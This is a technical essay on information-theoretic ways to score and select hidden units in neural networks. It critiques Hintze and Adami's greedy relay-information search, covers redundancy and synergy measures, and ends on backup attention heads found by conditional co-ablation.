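The greedy search can fail in the same way with binary units. Take the "or" network, whose output is 1 if at least one of two fair-coin units is on, and add a third unit that matches the output on 99% of inputs, with errors at random. The first two units determine the output, so removing the third loses no information, while removing either of the others loses 0.04 bit. The search therefore removes the third unit first, although it carries 0.74 bit by itself, and finishes with a unit that carries 0.31 bit. Hintze and Adami's warning about redundancy covers this example, since the third unit is redundant, but the example shows that redundancy can mislead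 the search without an exact copy or a tie.

Statisticians have long known of this problem. Cover and Van Campenhout (1977), in *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem*, proved that sets of measurements can rank in any order by their probability of error, as long as no set does worse than one of its subsets. This holds even when the measurements are jointly normal. Peña and Nilsson extended the result to discrete features with any number of states. If a search for the best set of k features skips even one candidate set, there is a distribution for which the skipped set is best, by as wide a margin as one likes. Both results concern classification error, and the examples above show that ranking by information has the same defect.

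Peña and Nilsson separate this problem from finding the smallest set with no loss. Backward elimination is guaranteed to solve the second problem under the positivity condition above, as long as no pattern leaves two classes tied for most likely. It also succeeds on the three-unit layer, though trivially, because every unit is needed to keep all 2.4 bits. Hintze and Adami pursue both goals in one run of their search, and the case for that search is considerably stronger when the goal is a set with no loss.

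Hintze and Adami's search does not always find the smallest zero-loss set. They describe a layer in which three units relay the information and two others carry the same information. Once the search has removed everything else, removing any one of these five loses no information. If it removes one of the pair first, the other becomes useless and the search ends with three units. If it removes one of the three first, the search ends with two. Random tie-breaking gives the larger set two times in five.

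The best set also depends on whether the analyst cares about information or accuracy. Peña and Nilsson give the example of a feature that changes the probability of one class from 0 to 1/3. The other class is the better guess either way, so the feature doesn't improve accuracy, but it carries 0.19 bits of information about the class if its two values are equally common.

### Searching more widely

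Hintze and Adami suggest branching the search to follow each option whenever several removals lose no information. This finds every minimal set that loses no information, because every intermediate set between the full layer and such a set contains it and so loses nothing either. But a layer made of ten duplicated pairs has 2^10 = 1,024 minimal sets, one for each choice of copies. They expected redundant sets to be uncommon and did not test the idea. Branching only on zero losses also leaves other ties unexplored. In the five-unit layer, whether Y_2 ranks highest depends on a tie between three removals that each lose 1 bit. With estimated scores, the program also needs a tolerance, because sampling error usually makes tied losses slightly different.

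Forward selection starts with no units and repeatedly adds the one that contributes the most information. On the three-unit layer, it picks Y_3 first and then Y_2, so it misses the best pair.

| Size of the set | Removing units | Adding units | Best set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y_1, 1.3 bits | Y_3, 1.6 bits | Y_3, 1.6 bits |
| 2 | Y_1 and Y_2, 2.3 bits | Y_2 and Y_3, 2.1 bits | Y_1 and Y_2, 2.3 bits |

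Each method finds either the best single unit or the best pair. No method that only adds or only removes units could find both, because the best pair doesn't contain the best single unit. Forward selection also has trouble with units that are informative only together. In the five-unit layer, it starts with a copy of A. Adding any one other unit then gives no further information, so a program that stops when the gain reaches zero never finds B. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) notes that backward elimination can in theory capture such interactions, because it starts with the full set.

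Floating search combines the two directions. A forward version adds a unit, then keeps dropping units as long as the smaller set beats the best one of that size found so far. On the three-unit layer it reaches Y_2 and Y_3, adds Y_1, and then drops Y_3, because Y_1 and Y_2 carry 2.3 bits and the earlier pair carries only 2.1. By then it has found the best set of each size, but this is not guaranteed in general. *A Distance-Based Branch and Bound Feature Selection Algorithm* (2012) works through a case in which forward selection misses the best set even when it can swap up to two features at the end, and states that similar cases exist for larger swaps.

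Only a method that accounts for every set is certain to find the best one. Branch and bound can do this without scoring every set, as long as the measure never rises when a unit is removed, which is why *FSinR* (2020) lists it beside exhaustive search. If a set of twelve units carries less information than the best known set of eight, none of its eight-unit subsets can beat that set, so the program can skip them. I(O;Y_R) meets this condition, but relay information conditioned on the removed units can rise when another unit is removed, so skipping subsets this way could discard the best set.

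An exhaustive search is practical for 20 units, and is the best choice for an analyst who needs the best set of a particular size. Each further unit doubles the number of sets. At the speed Hintze and Adami report, 30 units would take almost three years, even if scoring each set took no longer than it does for 20. Branch and bound can reduce that time, but how much depends on the data.

### When greedy selection has a guarantee

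Greedy methods do well when units have diminishing returns, meaning that adding a unit to a small set always helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. A measure with this property is called submodular. Information about an output is not submodular in general. Krause and Guestrin (2012) show this in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* with the exclusive or, where the first unit adds no information about the output and the second adds 1 bit.

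Krause and Guestrin also prove that information about a target is submodular if the variables are independent of one another given the target. In a hidden layer, this requires the units to vary independently across all inputs with the same output. A set of k units built by forward selection then carries at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the information in the best set of that size. This fraction is 75% for two units and 67% for five, and never falls below 1 − 1/e, about 63%. They also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a better constant for all such problems unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

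Hidden units probably violate this independence often. For example, in images of a 7, a thick stroke may raise the activations of several units at once. An exclusive-or pair violates it completely, since for a given output each unit determines the other.

The three-unit layer satisfies this condition because the output determines the state of every unit. The pair chosen by forward selection carries 2.1 of a possible 2.3 bits, or 91%, which is above the guaranteed 75%. Backward elimination still chose the wrong single unit, which was possible because the guarantee covers only adding units.

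Removing units one at a time can do arbitrarily badly under diminishing returns. Suppose ten units each carry a different fair bit of the output plus 0.1 bit that no other unit has, and an eleventh unit carries all ten fair bits. Removing the eleventh loses no information, while removing any other loses 0.1 bit, so the search removes the eleventh first. If it continues until one unit is left, that unit carries 1.1 bits, whereas the eleventh carried 10. This gap grows without limit as the example is extended to more units.

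A guarantee for removal has to restrict how much the cost of a unit can change as other units disappear. Karaca, Tihanyi and Kamgarpour (2021), in *Performance guarantees of forward and reverse greedy algorithms*, supply one that applies if we treat the information lost as a function of the removed set. It uses two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, γ, is the largest number for which removing a unit early always costs at least γ times what it would cost after further removals. The second, α, is the smallest number for which removing it late always costs at least 1 − α times what it would have cost earlier. For any fixed number of removals,

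greedy loss ≤ best possible loss / (γ(1 − α))

If the information lost by removing each unit stays the same whichever other units have been removed, γ is 1, α is 0, and the greedy search is optimal. A single pair of copies makes the right-hand side of the bound infinite, because removing one copy raises the loss from removing the other from 0 to a positive value, so γ becomes 0. The right-hand side is also infinite for an exclusive-or pair, where α becomes 1 because the loss from removing the second unit falls from 1 bit to 0 once the first is gone. Karaca and colleagues cite earlier proofs that no guarantee of this kind exists without limits on how much these losses can rise and fall.

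On the three-unit layer, the bound is finite but loose. The loss from removing a unit never falls as other units are removed, so α = 0. Removing Y_3 loses 0.1 bit if it goes first and 1.6 bits if it goes last, which gives γ = 1/16. Under this bound, the greedy search could lose up to 16 times the minimum. When it removes two units, it loses 1.1 bits, compared with a minimum of 0.8. In a trained layer where many units have first losses close to zero, the bound would usually be too large to be useful.

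More is known about linear regression, where backward elimination drops, at each step, the variable whose removal increases the squared error least. With the Gaussian formula for information and a single numerical output, ranking sets by information gives the same order as ranking them by squared error, so the results carry over. Ament and Gomes (2021), in *On the Optimality of Backward Regression*, report that earlier work proved backward elimination finds the best set if that set leaves a small enough error, but that computing how small the error must be was intractable. They derive new guarantees and propose methods that both add and remove variables.

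Karaca and colleagues suggest running both a forward and a reverse search and keeping the better result. For a layer of 20 units, this takes at most 420 evaluations instead of 210. On the three-unit layer, it finds the best set of both sizes, but it can't produce a single ranking because the two best sets are not nested.

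## A test on digit-recognition networks with known modules

The greedy search can miss the best set of units, and no useful guarantee applies to a trained layer, so it matters how often the search misses that set on real networks. Hintze and Adami tested it on two small networks that classify handwritten digits. They built one from separate parts, so they knew in advance which units should carry information about which digit. They ranked the units of both networks, compared the greedy choices with every other possible set, and switched off sets of units to see whether recognition suffered.

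### Two networks of the same shape

Both networks have 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image), a hidden layer of 20 hyperbolic tangent units, and ten outputs, one for each digit. Each network's answer is the digit with the highest output. The ordinary network learned all ten digits at once and reached 96% accuracy after 43 passes through the training images.

Hintze and Adami built the composite network from ten separate networks, each with two hidden units and one output. They trained each one to tell one digit from the other nine until it was right 98% of the time, which took much longer than training the ordinary network. They then joined the networks side by side and set every weight between one network's hidden units and another's output to zero. This left 20 nonzero weights out of 200 between the hidden layer and the outputs. They did not train the joined network further.

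On the standard mix of digits, a network that always answers "not a 7" is right about 90% of the time, so 98% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Still, by Fano's inequality, a network with 98% accuracy must relay at least 0.33 of the 0.469 bits available about whether the digit is a 7.

In the composite network, the two units trained on 7s should score high for that digit and the other 18 should score low. This is only approximately right. As Hintze and Adami note, units trained to recognise 1s may also respond to 7s, because the two digits look alike. In addition, the network returns "7" only if the output for 7 is higher than the other nine, so a strong response from the pair for 1 can prevent that answer. A unit outside the intended pair may therefore carry information about whether the network answers "7".

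### Recovering the pairs

Hintze and Adami calculated the aggregated relay information and the essentiality of each unit for each digit, giving 200 values of each measure per network. In the composite network, both measures identified the two units trained on each digit, apart from some sampling noise. Removing either unit of a pair caused a large drop in information, which suggests that the two units complement each other.

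A random guess at two of the 20 units has a 1 in 190 chance of naming the right pair for a given digit, and finding all ten pairs by luck is practically impossible. But the composite network is an easy case, because each module has only two units and the modules share no connections. An analyst could read the modules from the 20 nonzero output weights. Ranking units by the information each carries alone might also find the pairs, and Hintze and Adami do not report a comparison with that simpler method. The test shows that their method can find clearly separated modules, but it doesn't show that finding them requires relay information.

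Unit 16 in the composite network did not fit the pattern. It appeared to relay information about the digit 1, but its essentiality for that digit was zero, and Hintze and Adami describe it as entirely redundant. If they numbered the units pair by pair in digit order, unit 16 belongs to the pair for 8 (counting from 0) or 7 (counting from 1), not the pair trained on 1s.

The explanation depends on how the program calculated essentiality. If it removed unit 16 from the full layer, other units probably carried the same information. The search could have removed those units first, which would have made unit 16 necessary and kept it in the set until late. But if the program used the loss from removing unit 16 from the shrinking set, a zero may only mean that the search had just removed a partner unit, as happens with the second unit of an exclusive-or pair. Unit 16 would then be complementary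 rather than redundant. In both cases, an analyst with only the aggregated scores would have assigned it to the module for 1.

### Information spread across the ordinary network

No such pairs appeared in the ordinary network. Information about each digit was spread over many units with no visible structure, and any modules one might define would overlap heavily. Hintze and Adami call this smearing. They attribute it to backpropagation, the standard method of calculating how to adjust the weights, because it involves every weight in learning the whole task.

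The relaying units in this network often had low essentiality, which Hintze and Adami took as a sign of redundancy. They add that removing units one at a time doesn't properly reveal how the network organises its information.

The low essentiality is the evidence for redundancy, because information can be smeared over several units that are all essential. For example, four binary units can represent ten digits if each unit helps to recognise several of them. Removing any one unit leaves only eight patterns, too few to distinguish all ten digits.

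But comparing the two measures exaggerates the redundancy, because the running sum gives every unit removed late a high aggregated score. Too few images can also push leave-one-out scores towards zero. The composite network had the same number of units and still showed high essentiality, so this problem doesn't always hide essential units. The problem could still be worse in the ordinary network if its activations form more varied patterns.

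### Comparison with every possible set

To check the greedy search, Hintze and Adami calculated the relay information of all 1,048,575 non-empty sets of hidden units for each digit. They report that fewer than 0.9% of the sets held more information than the greedy choice. They attribute the search's failures to sampling noise and to redundant sets with the same information.

Only sets of the same size can be compared fairly, because larger sets usually carry more information. But the 0.9% figure combines all sizes, and the number of sets varies enormously with size.

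| Units in the set | Possible sets | 0.9% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | fewer than 1 |
| 2 | 190 | about 2 |
| 4 | 4,845 | about 44 |
| 10 | 184,756 | about 1,660 |
| All sizes | 1,048,575 | about 9,440 |

If the percentage held at every size, up to 1,660 sets of ten units could still be better than the greedy one. But it may not hold at every size. Only 6,195 sets have one to four units, less than 0.9% of the total, so the greedy search could pick the worst set at each of these sizes and still meet the reported figure if it did well at the larger sizes. That would be a serious failure, because someone looking for a compact module wants a small set.

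The greedy search scores 210 sets to produce one of each size from 1 to 20, or about ten sets per size. If an analyst instead drew ten random sets of a given size and kept the best, about 9% of all sets of that size would beat it on average. Matching the greedy search's 0.9% would take about 110 random sets at each size. The greedy search therefore appears to do much better than random search for the same effort, at least at the middle sizes, which make up most of the total.

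The percentage doesn't support Hintze and Adami's broader conclusion that the algorithm finds the minimal informative set in almost all cases, because a set can rank in the top 0.9% without being the best. The rank also doesn't measure how much information the greedy choice misses, since the better sets might carry 0.001 bit more or 0.1 bit more.

They also found that the best set of each size carried more information than any smaller set. The same was true of the earlier three-unit layer, whose best sets were not nested, so this result doesn't show that the greedy search works.

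### Switching off sets of units

The exhaustive search shows how well the algorithm maximises relay information, but not whether the network uses the units the algorithm selects. To test this, Hintze and Adami fixed the activations of sets of units at zero and measured the effect on the network's performance for each digit.

Larger sets tend to carry more information and cause more damage when switched off, so a correlation between information and damage could reflect set size. To account for this, they fitted a linear regression for each digit, predicting damage from relay information and set size. For every digit, the regression accounted for more than 75% of the variation in damage in the composite network (r² > 0.75) and more than 45% in the ordinary one (r² > 0.45). They conclude that relay information influences damage much more strongly than set size does, citing an F statistic above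 150,000.

Hintze and Adami attribute the r² values to relay information, but r² in a regression with two predictors normally measures the variance that both explain together. To find how much relay information adds, they would also need the r² for set size alone, which they don't report.

The regression coefficients, which they compare in a graph, don't settle the matter either, because the predictors have different scales. Relay information about one digit is at most 0.469 bit, while set size ranges from 1 to 20. If the damage rose in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the full range of one predictor, the coefficient would be about 2.1 per bit for relay information but about 0.05 per unit for set size, a 40-fold difference due to scale alone. Rescaling both predictors to the same spread before the regression would solve this, but Hintze and Adami don't mention doing so.

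The F statistic tests whether the apparent relation could be due to chance, and it grows with the number of data points. For a regression with two predictors and m data points,

F = (r²/2) / [(1 − r²)/(m − 3)]

An r² of 0.45 gives an F of about 430,000 if each of the 1,048,575 sets counts as a data point. The same r² gives an F of about 7 with 20 data points, even though the relation is equally strong.

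The formula also assumes that the data points are independent, but they are not, because the sets overlap. Each unit belongs to half of all the sets, and two sets of ten units may have nine in common. All the sets come from the same 20 units in one trained network. A huge F statistic is therefore weak evidence that another network would show the same relation. To test that, researchers would have to train many networks, run the regression on each, and compare the results.

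The r² values, which are more informative than the F statistic, show that damage followed the two predictors closely in the composite network and moderately in the ordinary one. The composite network's construction helps explain the difference. For any digit, a quarter of the sets contain both units trained on it, half contain one, and a quarter contain neither. Information and damage should therefore fall mostly into three groups, which a straight line can fit well. Hintze and Adami similarly attribute the weaker relation in the ordinary network to the wider spread of its information.

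The regression provides almost no evidence about the ranking of individual units. About 88% of the sets contain between 7 and 13 units, and only 20 sets contain a single unit. A high r² could therefore occur even if a unit's own score poorly predicted the damage from switching off only that unit.

Groups of units that carry more information are not always more vulnerable, either. Hintze and Adami's *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation* (2022) examined recurrent networks, which feed activations back into later calculations. Larger groups carrying more information were not more easily disrupted by random changes to the weights, although the researchers had thought they might be. The larger groups gave the networks redundancy, which protected them against noise.

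### Limits of the test and later work

The test used one small dataset, one hidden layer and one optimiser, Adam (a common variant of gradient descent). Hintze and Adami expect the method to work with other training procedures, though with a different distribution of information. They also expect the greedy search to fail more often in highly redundant networks. They designed the control themselves, and its cleanly separated modules suit the method. The ordinary network is more realistic, but nobody knows whether it has modules or which units would form them.

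They estimate that the greedy search could analyse a layer of 1,000 units in the 24 hours that an exhaustive search takes for 20. The arithmetic is roughly right, since a layer 50 times as wide requires about 2,500 times as many calculations, and 2,500 times 30 seconds is about 21 hours. The estimate assumes that scoring each set takes no longer in a wider layer, and it leaves out the much harder problem of estimating the probabilities from 60,000 images.

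As of October 2026, there appears to be no independent replication of the experiment and no published test of relay information on a larger network. The code for Hintzelab's *Entropy Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, including the greedy algorithm, is public, so other researchers could repeat or extend the test.

M. Sella's master's thesis at Dalarna University, *Tracing Computations in Deep Neural Networks*, dates from 2022, before the digit experiment appeared. Hintze and Adami cite it on how information measures and knockouts can disagree. Switching off some of a group of redundant units may do no harm even though they carry information, and adding noise to a unit with no function can still disturb the output.

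The closest sequel is a 2023 study by Sardar, Hintze and colleagues, which used relay information to examine dropout. This training technique randomly switches off units so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. The researchers trained 100 digit networks at each dropout rate, again with 20 hidden units, and used the aggregated scores to calculate how widely each network spread its functions over its units. They then tested the networks on images with small changes designed to cause errors.

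Dropout increased smearing over a wide range of rates. Networks with more smearing were easier to fool, but this correlation combines networks trained at different dropout rates. High rates both increased smearing and made networks easier to fool, so dropout itself could explain at least part of the correlation. Sardar and colleagues also tried hidden layers of 10 to 30 units, though they caution that their smearing measure may not be comparable between layers of different widths. They applied relay information to many more networks than the original experiment did, but did not report a test against known modules, an exhaustive search or knockouts.

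*Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) used other measures on larger networks, examining three kinds of convolutional network with five training runs of each. For each channel, the study used a Gaussian formula to look for a small group of other channels that could predict its activity almost as well as all the others together. In the deepest layers, this group reached the search's limit of ten for 67% to 78% of channels, so the information that could replace a channel was usually spread across many others. The study also ranked channels for removal by combining an information score with a measure of how few other channels could explain each one. This ranking was better than one based on the information score alone, but its Spearman correlation with the damage from removing channels was only 0.171.

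## Handling units that duplicate or complete one another

Any formula that uses only recorded activations gives two identical units the same score. In the five-unit layer, Y_1 and Y_2 both carry A, so an analyst who wants a small set of units should keep one and delete the other. No cut-off on the score can separate them. If both score 0, the analyst deletes both and loses A. If both score above 0, the analyst keeps a unit that adds nothing. Y_3 and Y_4 also have equal roles, but they give B only together, so the analyst has to keep both.

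Two numbers per unit work better than one. With the single-unit information first and the leave-one-out score second, the copies have (1, 0), the complementary units have (0, 1), and the unrelated unit has (0, 0).

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the information that several sources carry about a target into separate parts, an approach now known as partial information decomposition. For two units and the output there are four parts:

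- U_1, which only Y_1 provides
- U_2, which only Y_2 provides
- R, the redundant part, which either unit provides
- S, the synergistic part, which the units provide only together

A unit read alone provides its unique part and the redundant part, and both units together provide everything:

I(O;Y_1) = U_1 + R

I(O;Y_2) = U_2 + R

I(O;Y_1,Y_2) = U_1 + U_2 + R + S

Subtracting the second line from the third gives, by the chain rule,

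I(O;Y_1 | Y_2) = U_1 + S

The leave-one-out score is the sum of a unit's unique and synergistic information, and single-unit information is the sum of its unique and redundant information. The same equations hold in a wider layer if we treat all the other units, Y_−i, as one source.

Subtracting the single-unit information from the leave-one-out score leaves synergy minus redundancy (S − R), known as interaction information. Neuroscientists have used it to measure synergy, but Williams and Beer show that it can hide synergy when redundancy is also present. In one of their examples, the output is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. One unit shows whether the output is 2, and the other shows whether it is 1. By their measure, the units have 0.585 bit of redundant information, 0.333 bit of unique information each and 0.333 bit of synergistic information. S − R is therefore −0.252 bit, which suggests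 only redundancy, although both units are needed to identify a 0.

With three units, interaction information can't distinguish even fully redundant units from fully complementary ones. It is +1 bit both when the output is 1 only if an odd number of the units are on and when all three units are copies of the output.

### Why redundancy has no agreed measure

The three equations contain four unknowns, and Shannon's theory doesn't supply a fourth equation. *Hierarchical Quantification of Synergy in Channels* (2015) points out that a measure of synergy determines the redundant and unique parts, and vice versa.

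In the five-unit layer the choice makes no difference, as long as no part is negative. Y_1 has a leave-one-out score of 0, so its unique and synergistic parts are both 0 and its 1 bit is redundant. Y_3 has no single-unit information, so its 1 bit is synergistic. But in the "or" network, each unit has 0.311 bit alone and a leave-one-out score of 0.5 bit, and any value of R from 0 to 0.311 satisfies the equations without a negative part. As R increases over that range, each unit's unique information falls from 0.311 bit to 0 and the pair's synergy rises from 0.189 bit to 0.5 bit.

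Williams and Beer define redundancy by looking at each possible output separately. The information that unit i provides about a particular output o is

I(O=o;Y_i) = Σ_y p(y|o) log [p(o|y) / p(o)]

They take the smaller of the two units' values for each output and average over the outputs:

R = Σ_o p(o) min_i I(O=o;Y_i)

In the "or" network, each unit provides 1 bit about an output of 0 and 0.082 bit about an output of 1, so R is the average of these two values weighted by the probability of each output, 0.311 bit. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) reports the same mixture of redundancy and synergy for the logical "and", which is the "or" with 0 and 1 exchanged. Interaction information indicates only synergy for the "and".

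This definition's weakness is that it compares amounts of information and ignores their content. Suppose Y_1 = A and Y_2 = B are independent fair bits and the output is the pair (A,B). Each unit provides 1 bit about each of the four outputs, so R is 1 bit, although the units share no information. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) criticises the definition and adds the identity axiom, which requires R to equal the mutual information between the units when the output is the pair of them. In this example, that mutual information is 0.

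However, *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that with three units, no redundancy measure can satisfy both the identity axiom and Williams and Beer's axioms while keeping every part non-negative. For example, suppose three units carry A, B and A xor B, and the output consists of all three values. The layer carries 2 bits. Each unit shares 1 bit with the other two taken together, and the identity axiom counts each of those bits as a separate redundant part. These three parts add up to 3 bits, so another part has to be −1 bit.

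Researchers have responded by dropping or weakening different conditions. The reference list of *From Babel to Boole* (2023) includes more than a dozen papers on measuring redundant, unique or synergistic information. A practical way to rank units is to report both the single-unit information and the leave-one-out score, since neither depends on which conditions are dropped or weakened. These two values also bound the redundancy R, which is at least the single-unit information minus the leave-one-out score and at most the single-unit information.

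### Scoring a unit in every context

A unit can still matter when both of its numbers are zero, as in the five-unit layer with extra copies of Y_3 and Y_4. Treating the other units as a single source doesn't help, because all of the unit's parts are then 0. A full decomposition would keep the other units separate, but the number of parts grows from 4 for two units to 18 for three and to more than 5 × 10^22 for eight.

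An analyst can instead calculate what a unit adds in different contexts, where a context is any set of other units that the observer already knows. Venkatesh and colleagues take the largest value over all contexts:

F_i = max over C of I(O;Y_i | C)

(They apply the formula to any variable of interest, such as the true class. Here the variable is the output.)

Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover developed the underlying definition in *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2020) to follow a message through the brain. They required that information about the message never disappear from the system and later reappear. Measures that consider connections one at a time can fail this requirement, because two connections may carry the message only together, as Y_3 and Y_4 carry B. Under the 2020 definition, a connection therefore carries information about the message if it adds some in at least one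 context, and taking the maximum turns this yes-or-no test into a number.

In the five-unit layer, Y_1 and Y_2 each add the most information when the observer knows nothing else. Each then gives A, which is 1 bit, the most a binary unit can add. Y_3 adds 1 bit once the observer knows Y_4, because N turns B xor N into B. Likewise, Y_4 adds 1 bit once the observer knows Y_3. Y_5 is independent of the output and the other units taken together, so it adds nothing in any of its 16 contexts.

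The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members, averages over contexts. The analyst puts the units in a random order and credits each one with the information it adds to those before it. A unit's Shapley value is its average credit over all n! orders:

φ_i = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − 1 − |C|)! / n! ] · I(O;Y_i | C)

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in C come before unit i. Five units can be ordered in 120 ways. Y_1 adds 1 bit in the 60 orders where it comes before Y_2 and nothing in the other 60, so its value is 1/2 bit. Y_3 adds 1 bit in the 60 orders where it comes after Y_4, so its value is also 1/2 bit. Y_2 and Y_4 have the same values by symmetry. Y_5 never adds anything, so its value is 0.

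| Unit | Value | Single-unit information | Leave-one-out score | Largest over contexts | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y_1 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Y_2 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Y_3 | N | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Y_4 | B xor N | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Y_5 | unrelated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley values always add up to the information in the layer, here 2 bits, because the chain rule makes the credits add up to that total in every order.

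An analyst can delete all the units with zeros in the last two columns at once without losing any information. The Shapley value is a positively weighted average of nonnegative terms, so it is zero only if the unit adds nothing in any context, in which case the maximum is also zero. By the chain rule, deleting several such units together also loses nothing. In the layer with extra copies of Y_3 and Y_4, the four units that encode B would each have a maximum of 1 bit and a Shapley value of 1/4 bit, so none of them would appear safe to delete.

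Positive Shapley values are harder to use, because they are the same for copies and complementary units. Y_1 and Y_3 both have a Shapley value of 1/2 bit, but deleting Y_1 loses nothing, while deleting Y_3 loses 1 bit. Shapley values also shrink as a group grows. Ten copies of a one-bit output get 0.1 bit each, and so do ten units that determine a one-bit output only when all ten are known.

The choice of score depends on what the analyst wants to know, and the cost varies widely:

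| What the analyst wants to know | Score | Sets to evaluate for 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| How much the unit carries alone | Single-unit information | 20 |
| How much an observer loses without it | Leave-one-out score | 21 |
| How much it can add in the best context | Largest over contexts | 1,048,575 |
| Its share of the layer's total | Shapley value | 1,048,575, or about 20,000 for an estimate |

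The analyst can calculate both of the computationally demanding scores from one table of the information in every set of units, because I(O;Y_i | C) is the information in C and Y_i together minus the information in C. The analyst can also estimate Shapley values from random orders of the units. With 1,000 orders, which require about 20,000 sets, the estimate for a unit that adds 0 or 1 bit equally often has a standard error of 0.016 bit.

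Random sampling is less useful for the maximum. If the output is 1 when an odd number of 20 units are on, each unit adds information in only one of its 524,288 contexts, and a sample will almost certainly miss it. Taking the maximum also tends to select contexts with large estimation errors, because the upward bias of counted scores varies with the number of units in the context.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, record three numbers for each unit: its smallest gain over all contexts, its gain when read alone and its largest gain. They call the smallest gain unique, the increase from that to the gain alone redundant, and the further increase to the largest gain synergistic. If we measure gains as information about the output, the unique, redundant and synergistic parts are (0, 1, 0) for Y_1, (0, 0, 1) for Y_3 and all zero for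 Y_5. These parts distinguish the copies from the complementary units, and also work for the layer with extra copies of Y_3 and Y_4. But they don't settle the dispute over redundancy. In the "or" network, each unit has 0.311 bit of unique information and no redundancy by this method, whereas Williams and Beer's measure counts the same 0.311 bit as redundant.

Aghilar and colleagues measure gains as reductions in a fixed model's loss, replacing missing features with values drawn from a background distribution. They compare their method with scores that give each pair of features one signed number, positive for synergy and negative for redundancy. They prove that, for the exclusive or of three inputs, some of these pair scores are 0 and others are 1/4 or −1/4, although all three inputs are necessary. Their own method gives each input three numbers, 0, 0 and 1/2, which correctly indicate pure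 synergy. They claim only that signed scores fail in this minimal case. Calculating their numbers exactly requires evaluating every subset of features.

### Finding the sets that hold the information

Redundancy and synergy are properties of sets of units, so an analyst may prefer a list of sets to a score for each unit. Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022) search for such sets in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*. They choose a feature to locate, such as one output, and the fraction of its entropy that a set must account for. They calculate how much information sets of units carry about the feature, from the smallest set to the largest. A distinct informative set is one that reaches the required fraction and contains no smaller set that does so. The size of the smallest distinct informative set is the feature's fragmentation.

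In the five-unit layer, when a set must carry all of the entropy, A has a fragmentation of 1 and two distinct informative sets, {Y_1} and {Y_2}. B has a fragmentation of 2 and one set, {Y_3, Y_4}. The full output has a fragmentation of 3 and two sets, {Y_1, Y_3, Y_4} and {Y_2, Y_3, Y_4}. The analyst can see from these sets that either copy of A is enough and that Y_3 and Y_4 must be kept together.

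Bohm and colleagues tested the method on small networks of logic gates they had evolved in simulation. In one task, the network received a random bit at each step and had to report the bits it had received 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8 steps earlier. It had eight memory nodes, which form 255 non-empty sets, so a table of five outputs by 255 sets shows where each answer is stored. They ran the evolution 250 times for 40,000 generations, and 100 of the resulting networks performed perfectly.

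Some of these networks stored each answer in a single node. In another, two nodes, m2 and m7, each carried 0 bits about the fifth output but together carried the full 1 bit. Bohm and colleagues call this information encrypted, by analogy with the one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key by exclusive or. Without the key, the encrypted message carries no information about the original. The two nodes and the output each have an entropy of 1 bit, and any two of them have a joint entropy of 2 bits, but so do all three together. Any one of them can therefore serve as the key that links the other two.

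The network used this encryption to delay a bit. It combined the bit with the next input by exclusive or, stored the result in m7, and kept a copy of the next input in m2. Combining m7 with m2 then cancelled the next input and recovered the original bit. The researchers found this roundabout way of storing a bit fairly often. A third network spread one answer over three nodes.

In a second task, the networks had to catch or avoid falling blocks. Among networks that did this perfectly, those with more complex information flow lost more performance when the researchers mutated them. This held for both the logic networks and small recurrent neural networks. The researchers measured complexity by counting the links needed to explain each node's state, so the result concerns fragmentation and encryption together.

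Bohm and colleagues avoid partial information decomposition because Williams and Beer's measure of information about one particular output is not additive, so the amounts gained from successive observations need not add up to the total. Williams and Beer acknowledge this trade-off, since the additive alternative can be negative. Fragmentation analysis requires only ordinary mutual information, but the number of sets limits it to small networks. A layer of 20 units has a manageable 1,350 sets of up to three units, but locating a feature spread over ten units would take hundreds of thousands of evaluations. When several sets predict the same feature, we can't tell from the recordings which one the network uses. Bohm and colleagues could rule out some of the sets by checking which nodes had connections to the feature.

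### Backups that take over after damage

Switching units off one at a time has the same problem with duplicates. Some networks also have backup units that contribute almost nothing until another unit fails, which is called self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for these backups by first switching off a known group of units.

One study examined attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between positions in a text. In the main example, GPT-2-small, which has 144 heads, has to complete a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives a drink to someone. Earlier research had identified three primary heads that help the model answer "Mary" and eight backup heads. The model's preference for "Mary" is measured as the score, or logit, it gives that name minus the score it gives "John". Switching off the three primary heads lowers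 this difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the backup heads roughly triple their contribution. Switching off the primary and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Gong and colleagues prove that a backup can be impossible to identify in the intact model. In their toy example, the model's support for the right answer is

q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 if the primary unit works and 0 if it doesn't, and b is 1 if the backup is on and 0 if it is off.

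| Backup | Primary working | Primary switched off |
|---|---|---|
| On | 1 | 1 |
| Off | 1 | 0 |

While the primary works, the backup has no effect. In the intact model, it has the same activation as an irrelevant unit that is always on and has no connection to the answer. Both units also have zero effect when switched off and zero gradient (the response to a tiny change in activation), so no score based on these quantities can distinguish them. The information scores can't either, because both activations are constant and so carry no information in any context. A copied unit is easier to detect because its activation varies with the output, so its single-unit information reveals it.

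Conditional co-ablation therefore tests each candidate head u twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the primary set P:

score(u) = E(effect of u with P removed) − E(effect of u in the intact model)

The effect is the change in the logits of all possible next words when head u is switched off. E measures its size as

E = average over inputs of Σ_k p_k (v_k − v̄)²

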